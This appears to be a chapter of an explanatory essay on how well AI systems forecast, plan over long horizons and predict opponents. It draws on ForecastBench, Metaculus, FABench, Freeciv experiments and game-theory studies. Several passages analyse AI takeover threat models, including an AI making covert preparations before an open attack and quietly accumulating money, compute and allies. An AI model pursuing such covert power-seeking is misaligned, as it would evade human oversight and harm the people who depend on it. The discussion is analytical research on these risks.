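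### A subject where superforecasters did badly

Superforecasters are accurate across many subjects, but the clearest exception is progress in AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

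Superforecasters, who are generalists, and domain experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were much further off. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the progress that actually occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts had given it 24.6 percent.

This is fewer separate failures than it seems, because the AI questions were not independent. If the whole field moves faster than expected, a forecaster gets most of them wrong together. The result still suggests a weakness in the general method. Good forecasters lean on base rates and expect things to stay much as they are, which works well for borders and governments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, even tells its own AI forecasters that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually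 changes slowly. In a field where capabilities double within months, this habit keeps producing forecasts that are too low until the forecaster notices that the subject is different, which probably takes some knowledge of it.

De Neufville himself wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he suspected that they were the wrong tool for the job. He still thinks the comparison was probably right at the time. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that the machines were close to human performance. (He had by then begun working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

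### ForecastBench and the frozen baseline

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI forecasting. Half of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. People bet on events in a prediction market, so the price of a bet works roughly as a probability.

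The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model review their reasoning before producing a final forecast. It also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions alone, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgement, because language models can easily look up data and compute base rates.

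"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and the *p*-values (0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind) gave no strong reason to reject it. A real difference could easily produce *p*-values this high if there are few questions.

The superforecasters also hadn't made a forecast for ForecastBench since 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. It adds that the people in the baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of what makes superforecasters good. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of its baseline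 as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Forecasts from 2024 and 2026 were made on different questions, so any comparison depends on how scores are adjusted for difficulty. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own squared error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, reports scores adjusted this way. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that had since resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was slightly better, at −0.0220.

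The published index is harder to interpret than these scores. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts in the meantime, but their index fell because harder questions had entered the pool that sets the scale.

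Forecasters on ForecastBench also see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price, and none did demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, little better than a coin flip, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

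A large part of everyone's accuracy on these questions therefore came from the market, which limits what the scores can show about whether accuracy carries over from one subject to another. A forecaster who starts from a good market price and improves on it a little will look equally capable in every subject that has a market. But a strategist often has to forecast things nobody is betting on, such as how a supplier will react to an offer that is still secret.

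Good Judgment makes a similar point using a test by the *Financial Times* on US interest-rate decisions. The newspaper's AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and its own explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters gave the September 2025 rate cut a probability of 100 percent beforehand, while the market's estimate was in the low nineties and the AI's had fallen below 90. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because it is a single decision and a policy of forecasting 100 percent badly hurts a forecaster's accuracy when it fails. The AI's dependence on the market is better evidence, because it concerns how the system reaches its answers.

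### Professionals, amateurs and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a comparison without some of these problems. It pools the forecasts of ten professionals, whom it selects for their records on the platform, and compares them with the pooled forecasts of ten AI systems ("bots") on the same questions at the same time. It chooses the bots by their performance on other questions. The professionals get three days and can read one another's forecasts and comments, which the bots never see. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

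$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

If the bots say 0.8 and the professionals say 0.9, the bots score −11.8.

The professionals outscored the bots in all six comparisons through summer 2026. In the four comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, with no sign of catching up. They then scored −1.25 in spring 2026 (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*) and −0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3 percent, far too small to distinguish from luck.

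The professionals still looked stronger individually. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring. By the summer only four did, although professionals held six of the top ten places.

In September 2026, bots came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anybody. No AI had won it before. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat bots from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

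The Cup's results are noisy because it has hundreds of entrants and only about fifty questions. In the spring edition, humans took the top two places and a bot came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) warned that luck plays a large part in every such competition. On 20 August, about two weeks before the summer edition ended, humans were still second and third, but a few late results changed the order.

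### Accuracy by subject

All these comparisons combine results from different subjects. Wang and colleagues separate them in FABench, a set of 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. Models with search could use news archives and the web, but not prediction-market sites or anything published later. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without search.

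With search, the five best models all scored between 57 and 58.4 on the Brier Index, a little below Ben in the example. Averaged over the models, scores by subject varied much more:

| Subject | Mean Brier Index with search |
|---|---|
| Health | 63.2 |
| Weather | 49.8 |
| Culture | 49.1 |

In weather and culture, the models did slightly worse than someone who always gives a probability of 0.5. The gap between the easiest and hardest subjects was 14 points, while the gap between the best and worst of the eight models was under 7. So an average over all subjects is a poor guide to how much to trust a model's forecast on a particular subject.

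The scores don't show that the models are better at forecasting health than culture, because the health questions may have been easier. Many were about whether something already announced would happen on schedule. Some subjects also had as few as 13 questions. Only a comparison with people's forecasts on the same questions could settle this, and FABench doesn't have one by subject. It does have market prices for 54 questions, and on those the better models were about as accurate as the market.

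How much a model researched mattered more than what it already knew. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, scoring 55.0, but with search it read less than one page per question and improved by only 2.4 points. Kimi K3 started at 51.4, read far more, and improved by 5.8 points, finishing almost level with Claude. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between pages read and improvement was 0.83. Eight models is a small sample, but the pattern resembles Mellers and colleagues' finding that motivation was one of the things that distinguished superforecasters from other people.

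Forecasters can do research on any subject, but how much it improved their accuracy varied by subject. It helped most in technology, health and culture, where a company or regulator had often published the decisive information. In geopolitics the average gain was small or negative, and Kimi K3 lost 4.8 points by looking things up. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of what it could find there was commentary and competing predictions. Models also misused what they found. Some gave more weight to a specific rumour than to a newer official statement, and others applied a fact about one case to a similar case.

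### Why the results seem to conflict

Within a few months, reports appeared that AI had matched superforecasters, that professionals still beat bots, and that a bot had won the Metaculus Cup. These results came from different contests.

| Test | Human side | AI side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Median of 39 superforecasters, working separately in 2024 | Single systems, some combining several models | No significant difference |
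| Metaculus, spring and summer 2026 | Ten professionals, pooled, with discussion | Ten best bots, pooled | Professionals ahead, not significantly |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Hundreds of individuals, not necessarily the world's best | Individual bots | AIs first, second and fifth |
| FABench, 54 questions | Market price | Single models with search | About level |

The human side differs most. Pooling forecasts removes many individual errors, so ten professionals together are harder to beat than any one of them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reasonably complained that ForecastBench was therefore unfair to the models, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. Good Judgment complains, also reasonably, that it is unfair to the humans, because the people in that crowd never talked to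 each other.

Professional forecasters clearly beat bots in mid-2025, but by the following spring they no longer clearly did. None of the 2026 results shows a gap between the best humans and the best AI systems that is large compared with the noise. Together, the results are consistent with the best AI systems now being roughly level with the best humans on questions that resolve within months, though a team of professionals who discuss their forecasts may still be slightly better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) goes a little further and says that AI equals or beats top humans on such questions, but that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier.

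### A prediction about geopolitics

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argued that unavoidable randomness limits how accurately anyone can forecast such events, and that human forecasters are already close to that limit.

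So far the prediction has held. The Metaculus comparison matches its terms most closely, because it uses a team of trained people, and the bots have never won it. But the Metaculus questions range from elections to car deliveries, and neither Metaculus nor the Forecasting Research Institute has published a separate comparison for geopolitics. The weak results of research on FABench's geopolitical questions also fit the prediction, but they could mean only that current models are bad at weighing commentary.

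The reasoning behind the prediction is harder to assess. AI systems should catch up with humans and then stop improving if humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and keep improving if they aren't. Both views predict what happened in 2026, so scores from the next few years will be much better evidence. In 2024 it was possible to forecast at least somewhat more accurately than the market, since the superforecasters' squared error was about 17 percent lower than the market's on the ForecastBench questions.

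Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasting could still give an AI strategist an advantage. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while the startup FutureSearch delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An AI planner whose forecasts were no better than a good human team's could check hundreds of plans in the time the team needs to check one.

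## Forecasting the distant results of one's own actions

An AI planner that can check hundreds of plans needs a forecast of what would follow from each one. Forecasting tournaments mostly score predictions about elections, prices and other events that the forecaster doesn't influence, and their questions usually resolve within months. A strategist has to predict what would happen over the next five years if the company built a factory now, and also what would happen if it didn't, although only one of those futures will occur.

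### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability of an event *Y*. A conditional forecast gives the probability of *Y* given that another event or action *X* occurs. A causal forecast, which is the kind a strategist needs, gives the probability of *Y* if somebody makes *X* happen. Statisticians write these as *P*(*Y*), *P*(*Y* | *X*) and *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)).

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example of how much the probability of an outcome if an action is taken can differ from the action's effect on that outcome. The company used the language model Claude Opus 5 to estimate the probability that AI would cause a disaster costing more than $1 billion. The estimate was 62 percent if the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8 percent if it didn't. A legislator could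 easily, and mistakenly, conclude that a pause would make a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

Claude's explanation was different. It gave the pause only a 1.5 percent chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress and the president would agree to one so quickly only after an enormous shock. A world with a pause is therefore probably one where something has already gone badly wrong.

The plain forecast follows from these numbers:

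$$P(Y) = 0.015 \times 0.62 + 0.985 \times 0.08 \approx 0.088$$

Now suppose a pause would have no effect on the damage. The causal forecast would then be 8.8 percent with or without a pause. The conditional forecasts could both be accurate, and a legislator who voted based on the difference between them would still be making a mistake.

One remedy is to compare like with like. The forecaster estimates the chance of a disaster with and without a pause in a world that has had a shock, does the same for a world that hasn't, and weights the results by how likely each world is:

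$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_{z} P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

Here *z* stands for the background circumstances. The formula works only if *z* includes everything that affects both the action and the outcome, and nothing that the action causes. Astral Codex Ten points out that ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That is too many to ask a person to forecast, but an AI system could do it for a modest fee. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

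FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. The company says this works if one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. Its evidence is that the system's reasoning looks like a good human adviser's, which is weak support for a claim about a product it sells. The conditions fit a foundation awarding a grant. They fit the first step of a long plan much better than the tenth, because the planner will take the tenth step years later, if at all, and still has to predict the circumstances.

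Causal forecasts are also hard to check. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes accuracy about actions that someone might take after seeing the forecast from accuracy about other actions, and notes that the forecast can affect which actions someone might take. A company that wrongly predicts that a merger would be disastrous will call it off and never discover the error.

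According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI systems that did badly on ordinary conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts the blog interviewed a year later expected gradual improvement, but still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters at such questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

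### Replaying a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), by researchers at the institute, uses the game Freeciv to test forecasts that no real-world tournament could score. Freeciv is a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight. Researchers can save a game and play on from the same position with and without a single change, so they can observe both futures.

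A language model receives a report on the game at turn 60, with tables of each civilization's cities, money and technology and a history of events. It then forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, 30 turns apart, up to turn 270. One question might be whether a certain civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Control questions about turn 60 showed that the models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their errors came from forecasting.

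Nine models, all from 2025, had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.287 at 150 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. In a companion analysis, they forecast a level that a civilization's treasury had only a 10 percent chance of falling below. At the two longest ranges, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. A strategist who underestimated risk in this way would keep too little in reserve.

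To test causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game, either made one civilization a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, and ran the altered game forward. They told the models about the change, asked for new forecasts, and scored both the new and the original forecasts against what happened in the altered game. All nine models scored better on average with the new forecasts, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

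A separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine, is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, but it worsened to 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was responding to the change itself, since adding an "if" made no difference. But a score of 0.360 means that the model responded to the switch but predicted its effects badly, or that the altered game was much harder to predict.

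Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations. Each forecast is scored against a single continuation of the game, so luck affects the result. They suggest running the same position many times to measure how often each outcome occurs. Ten people who tried 24 of the numerical questions did no better as a group than they would have by spreading their probability evenly over the possible answers, so there is no useful human baseline yet. The computer opponents also follow fixed rules, whereas human opponents would notice a change of government and adapt.

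### The case for diminishing returns

Even with better causal forecasting, the distant results of an action would still be hard to predict. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI that can plan over years.

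They begin by distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge or winning a chess game is a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its own merits. Making a company as valuable as possible over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal.

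People facing a long-term AI would have short-term AI systems to write software, find security flaws and run simulations. Barak and Edelman think developers might even extract such systems from a long-term AI. The long-term AI therefore has to be much better than people at choosing the strategy, the one thing they would still do themselves.

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would be much better than people at forecasting the distant results of its actions. In a complicated system, even the best forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks, until it is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Sophisticated weather models predict tomorrow's weather far better than historical averages do, but are hardly better for a day several months away. If politics and business behave similarly, a brilliant forecaster and a competent one will make equally poor forecasts of the distant future,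 and a plan with many branches of moves and countermoves will depend on guesses. An AI's advantage would be greatest over intermediate time spans, so it would be more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

They also argue that long plans are hard to learn through training. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a series of steps, and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. The risks compound, as they do when a system carries out a long plan, so the chance of reaching the reward is 37 percent for 100 steps but about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, the system would almost never find out what a good plan looks like. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try again, which a chief executive can't do.

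This training argument is weaker than the one about unpredictability. Commenters on the essay pointed out that language models learn a good deal from text about how the world changes over years, although they are trained only to predict the next word. A planner can also break a long task into short steps and get feedback on each, as Barak himself expects future systems to do. Neither reply makes the distant future easier to predict.

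### How quickly errors grow

The claim about unpredictability has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a forecast starts with a small error *e*₀ in measuring the present, and the error doubles every *d* days. After *t* days it is

$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens after

$$T = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right)$$

If errors double every *d* days, making the first measurement *k* times more accurate extends the forecast by *d* log₂ *k* days. With a doubling time of two days, a thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days (2 × 9.97), and a millionfold improvement adds about 40.

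| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra range if errors double every 2 days | Extra range if errors double every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 days | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 days | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 days | 40 years |

The last column shows how much depends on the doubling time. Twenty extra years of foresight would be an enormous advantage in politics, but nobody has measured how fast errors double there. There is probably no single rate, since a rumour can bring down a bank within days, while the number of forty-year-olds in 2050 is already fairly predictable. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences at the start can become large ones, not that societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

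One commenter argued that technology and wealth have grown along steady trends for a very long time, so the distant future is partly predictable. Barak replied that a simple rule usually captures the predictable part best, and that following such a rule doesn't take much intelligence. This is a good reply for trends that everyone knows about, but it is less convincing for simple trends that nobody has found yet, because finding them may take a lot of intelligence.

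The Freeciv results are a rough check on the idea that ability matters less when forecasting further ahead. Across 31 models, the rank correlation between general capability and forecasting accuracy fell from 0.63 at 30 turns to 0.29 at 150 turns, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but rose again to 0.56 at 210 turns. Perhaps the late game is easier to reason about because the strongest civilization has usually won by then. The correlation also shows only how consistently better models made better forecasts, not how large their advantage was.

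### Evidence from society

Research on people's lives gives Barak and Edelman some support. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues reported on 160 teams that had tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were fifteen. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and could use any method they liked. Their best predictions of outcomes such as school grades and eviction were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four predictors.

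This might mean only that the data left out what mattered. Travis Martin and colleagues examined this possibility in a 2016 study of how widely posts spread on Twitter. Even with very detailed data about the posts and the people who wrote them, their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated a similar network, where they could know everything. Near-perfect prediction was possible there in principle, but even slight uncertainty about a post's quality considerably lowered the limit on accuracy.

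Both studies concern individual cases, where luck is a large part of the result. A strategist often cares about totals, such as how many families in a city will be evicted. Individual luck partly cancels out in a total, but it doesn't when the outcome depends on one minister or general.

There is very little evidence about forecasts over decades, because researchers and gamblers don't want to wait that long. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot". In it, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists had been better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve long-range forecasts on some subjects. All the forecasters were human, so the study can't show whether a far more capable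 machine would have done better on borders.

### Chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman also look for diminishing returns in who becomes a leader. They use Swedish men's average scores on the army's cognitive tests, from research by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
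| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Even the heads of large companies scored lower than doctors, though they earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that companies pay so much yet fail to hire people who are clever enough.

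The averages show who gets these jobs, not how much intelligence helps in them. Medical schools select heavily for exam results, while company boards also want experience, charm, stamina, good connections and a willingness to relocate. Few people have all of these as well as an extraordinary test score.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that suitability for the job is the sum of *n* unrelated traits that all count equally, and that companies hire people three standard deviations above average in overall suitability. Their average intelligence will then be only

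$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations above the general average. With four traits this is 1.5. With twelve it is 0.87, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large Swedish companies. Yet in this model intelligence has no diminishing returns at all, because each additional standard deviation improves performance by the same amount, however clever the person already is.

The figures suggest that companies look for much more than intelligence in a leader, but the figures can't show that intelligence stops helping at some point. Scores also rise with company size, as one would expect if intelligence mattered more in harder jobs, although large companies may simply attract better candidates of every kind. Edelman later conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

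The comparison also covers only the narrow range of human ability. One commenter imagined a chief executive of Amazon who reads a thousand pages of summaries a day, all written by other people. An AI could take in the company's raw data, which is many millions of times larger, and notice patterns that no summary mentions. Swedish test scores can't show how useful that would be. Barak and Edelman could answer that short-term AI systems would find the same patterns and report them to a human executive. But if those systems did nearly all the analysis and the executive usually accepted it, the executive would not really be choosing the strategy.

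### Winning without seeing far ahead

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* similarly argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that large social systems are too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever they are. It doubts that a superintelligence could perfectly predict battles or steer elections. This is probably right, but a strategist only has to forecast better than its opponents.

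The equation for error growth shows how large such an advantage could be. If one side's measurements are a thousand times better and errors double every two days, it can forecast about 20 days further ahead than its opponent. Beyond that, neither side can forecast. A general who can forecast the weather even one day further ahead than the enemy may win a battle because of it. A series of victories won through short-range forecasts can decide a war, even though Barak and Edelman are right that the advantage disappears at long range.

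An advantage too small to notice in any single decision can also add up over many. Suppose two sides compete over many separate, equally important decisions, and one side has a 52 percent chance of winning each. Its chance of winning more than half of them is about 62 percent over 100 decisions, 89 percent over 1,000, and over 99.9 percent over 10,000.

The calculation requires the decisions to be independent, but a company that misunderstands its customers will make the same mistake thousands of times. It also suits trading or advertising much better than a takeover, which may depend on a few very large decisions. Barak and Edelman would point out that people with good short-term AI systems could have the same small advantages. One commenter replied that people would then depend on those systems for their defence, and the systems might not be trustworthy.

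A planner can also revise its plan as events unfold. If errors double every two days but the planner measures the situation again every two days, its error never grows to more than twice the starting size. This lets it work towards a goal ten years away without a ten-year forecast.

Forecasting usually gets easier as an event approaches. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) explain that more and better information becomes available, so forecasters can improve their Brier scores just by waiting to answer. They proposed a score that gives more weight to late errors, which are less excusable, and tested it on 9,694 forecasters from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Their results suggest that probability training and teamwork, which earlier research recommended, may not improve foresight measured this way.

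A strategist may need almost the opposite measure. Someone deciding whether to build a dam needs an accurate forecast before construction starts, and even a perfect one afterwards is worth much less. Revising forecasts therefore helps more when more of a plan's steps are reversible. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI can adjust its covert preparations until someone notices them, but it can't undo an open attack.

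Revising a plan well also requires knowing which events to watch for. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find early signs of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed experts to produce questions that would resolve much sooner, then asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their forecast for 2100. On average, the new questions resolving in 2030 were nine times more informative than popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. A question was more informative the more the superforecasters expected its answer to change their forecasts, and nobody will know for decades whether those changes would be right. A planner could still use the same method to decide in advance which events should make it change its plan.

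A planner that can't predict the distant future can still collect things that are useful in almost any future, such as money, computing power and allies. One commenter suggested that an AI with a harmful long-term goal might do this because the future is hard to predict, and that it might not need to be better than a person at long-range planning. If so, limits on forecasting would rule out detailed ten-year plans but not the gradual accumulation of power. Whether an AI succeeded in gaining power this way would depend largely on how people responded.

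## Predicting what an opponent will do

Predicting an opponent differs from forecasting a storm because an opponent can act on what it expects you to do. A rival company that expects you to cut prices, for example, may cut its own first. Predicting an opponent therefore includes predicting what it expects of you, and the opponent has the same problem. One approach from game theory is to look for choices that would still make sense if all the players had predicted one another correctly.

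### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs to you are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting is a player's best response to either choice the other player makes. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, although each would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

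In some games the players have to randomize. Suppose a seeker and a hider each pick one of two places, and the seeker wins a point if the places match and loses one if they don't. If the hider picks the first place with probability *q*, a seeker who always looks there can expect

$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

points per round. A hider who favours the first place slightly, with *q* = 0.6, gives away 0.2 points a round. At *q* = 0.5 the seeker can expect nothing, however clever the seeker is. The equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities.

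Random play is safe in this game because it averages zero against any opponent, but this means it gains nothing on average even against a hider who picks the same place every time. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent, and acting on the prediction creates a pattern that the opponent can predict.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, then about $13.

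The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so no sensible player chooses more than that. If everyone knows this, nobody should choose more than 44.4, and repeating the same reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on down to 0.

Level-*k* reasoning describes players who stop partway. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks something obvious, such as the midpoint of 50. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Ignoring the small effect of a player's own number on the average, a level-*k* player chooses

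$$x_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

In Nagel's four groups, 67 people in all, the average first choice was 36.7, so the ideal number was about 24.5.

| Reasoning | Choice | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.5 |

Nobody chose 0, which would have been only a point closer to the winning number than 50, a number someone might pick without thinking. Three steps of reasoning led to a slightly worse guess than one. About a quarter of the players chose numbers near 22 and so played almost as well as possible.

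A level-3 player goes wrong by assuming that everyone else is at level 2. The cognitive hierarchy model, which the economist Colin Camerer and two colleagues published in 2004, assumes instead that players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. If a share *f*(*h*) of people are at level *h*, a level-*k* player expects to meet them with probability

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}$$

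Suppose the levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5. A level-2 player then expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, predicts an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and chooses 26.7. A level-3 player chooses 23.9. Players at very high levels choose about 22.3, because they expect most people to stop reasoning after a few steps.

Reasoning deeply means carrying out many of these steps, while modelling an opponent well means knowing how many the opponent will take. Someone who can go one step further than the opponent gains nothing from more depth, but may gain a great deal from better information. The best choice also depends on who is playing. Game theorists choose 0 much more often than students do, so a number that wins among students could easily lose among game theorists.

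Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Their median choices fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. The most common choice remained about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, so choices fell because players started from a lower average each round, not because they had learned to reason more deeply.

### Theory-of-mind tests

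Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". A standard test is a story in which a character has a false belief, for example because somebody moved an object while she was out of the room. Language models often answer questions about such stories correctly, but small changes to the story can make them answer incorrectly. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 answered that a person looking at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" believed it contained chocolate.

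Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the tests have another limitation. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) points out that a story stays the same whatever the model answers. In a repeated game, each move gives the opponent new information, and the opponent may change its behaviour in response. A high score on stories is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict an opponent whose behaviour changes during the game.

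### Language models in simple games

A model can calculate an equilibrium without knowing anything about its particular opponent, and the best models now do this well in small games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new betting games with hidden information and held a tournament of twelve models. No model could have seen these games in training. In 27 games with a known solution, the strongest models did as well as equilibrium play would have, while weaker ones lost to it. Models also tended to win by more when the researchers told them the opponent's strategy.

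Language models' success in famous games may come from memory rather than calculation. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that giving a model solved examples reduced its success rate from 34 to 10 percent on games with two choices per player, probably because the model copied a pattern instead of calculating. But training on small games raised the success rate from 2 to 61 percent on unseen games with five to seven choices per player, so models can learn a method that carries over to larger games.

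Repeated games test whether a model uses what it learns about its opponent. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2022 and 2023 play 144 kinds of two-choice game against one another, for ten rounds each. GPT-4 did best, earning 85 percent of the points it could have earned if both players had always played in its favour. It earned 87 percent in games like the prisoner's dilemma, but only 80 percent in games where the players want to make the same choice and disagree about which one.

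In one of these games, two players each choose football or ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the first gets 7 and the second gets 10. If their choices differ, neither gets any points. People often take turns, both choosing football in one round and ballet in the next. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated, it chose football every time, so their choices matched only half the time.

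GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but didn't act on its predictions. When the researchers asked it to forecast the next move, it got the alternation right from round five, or from round three if it was only watching. When they made it predict before choosing, it began to take turns. In games with 195 people, making GPT-4 predict first led to more matching choices and higher scores for the people in the football game, but didn't change their scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

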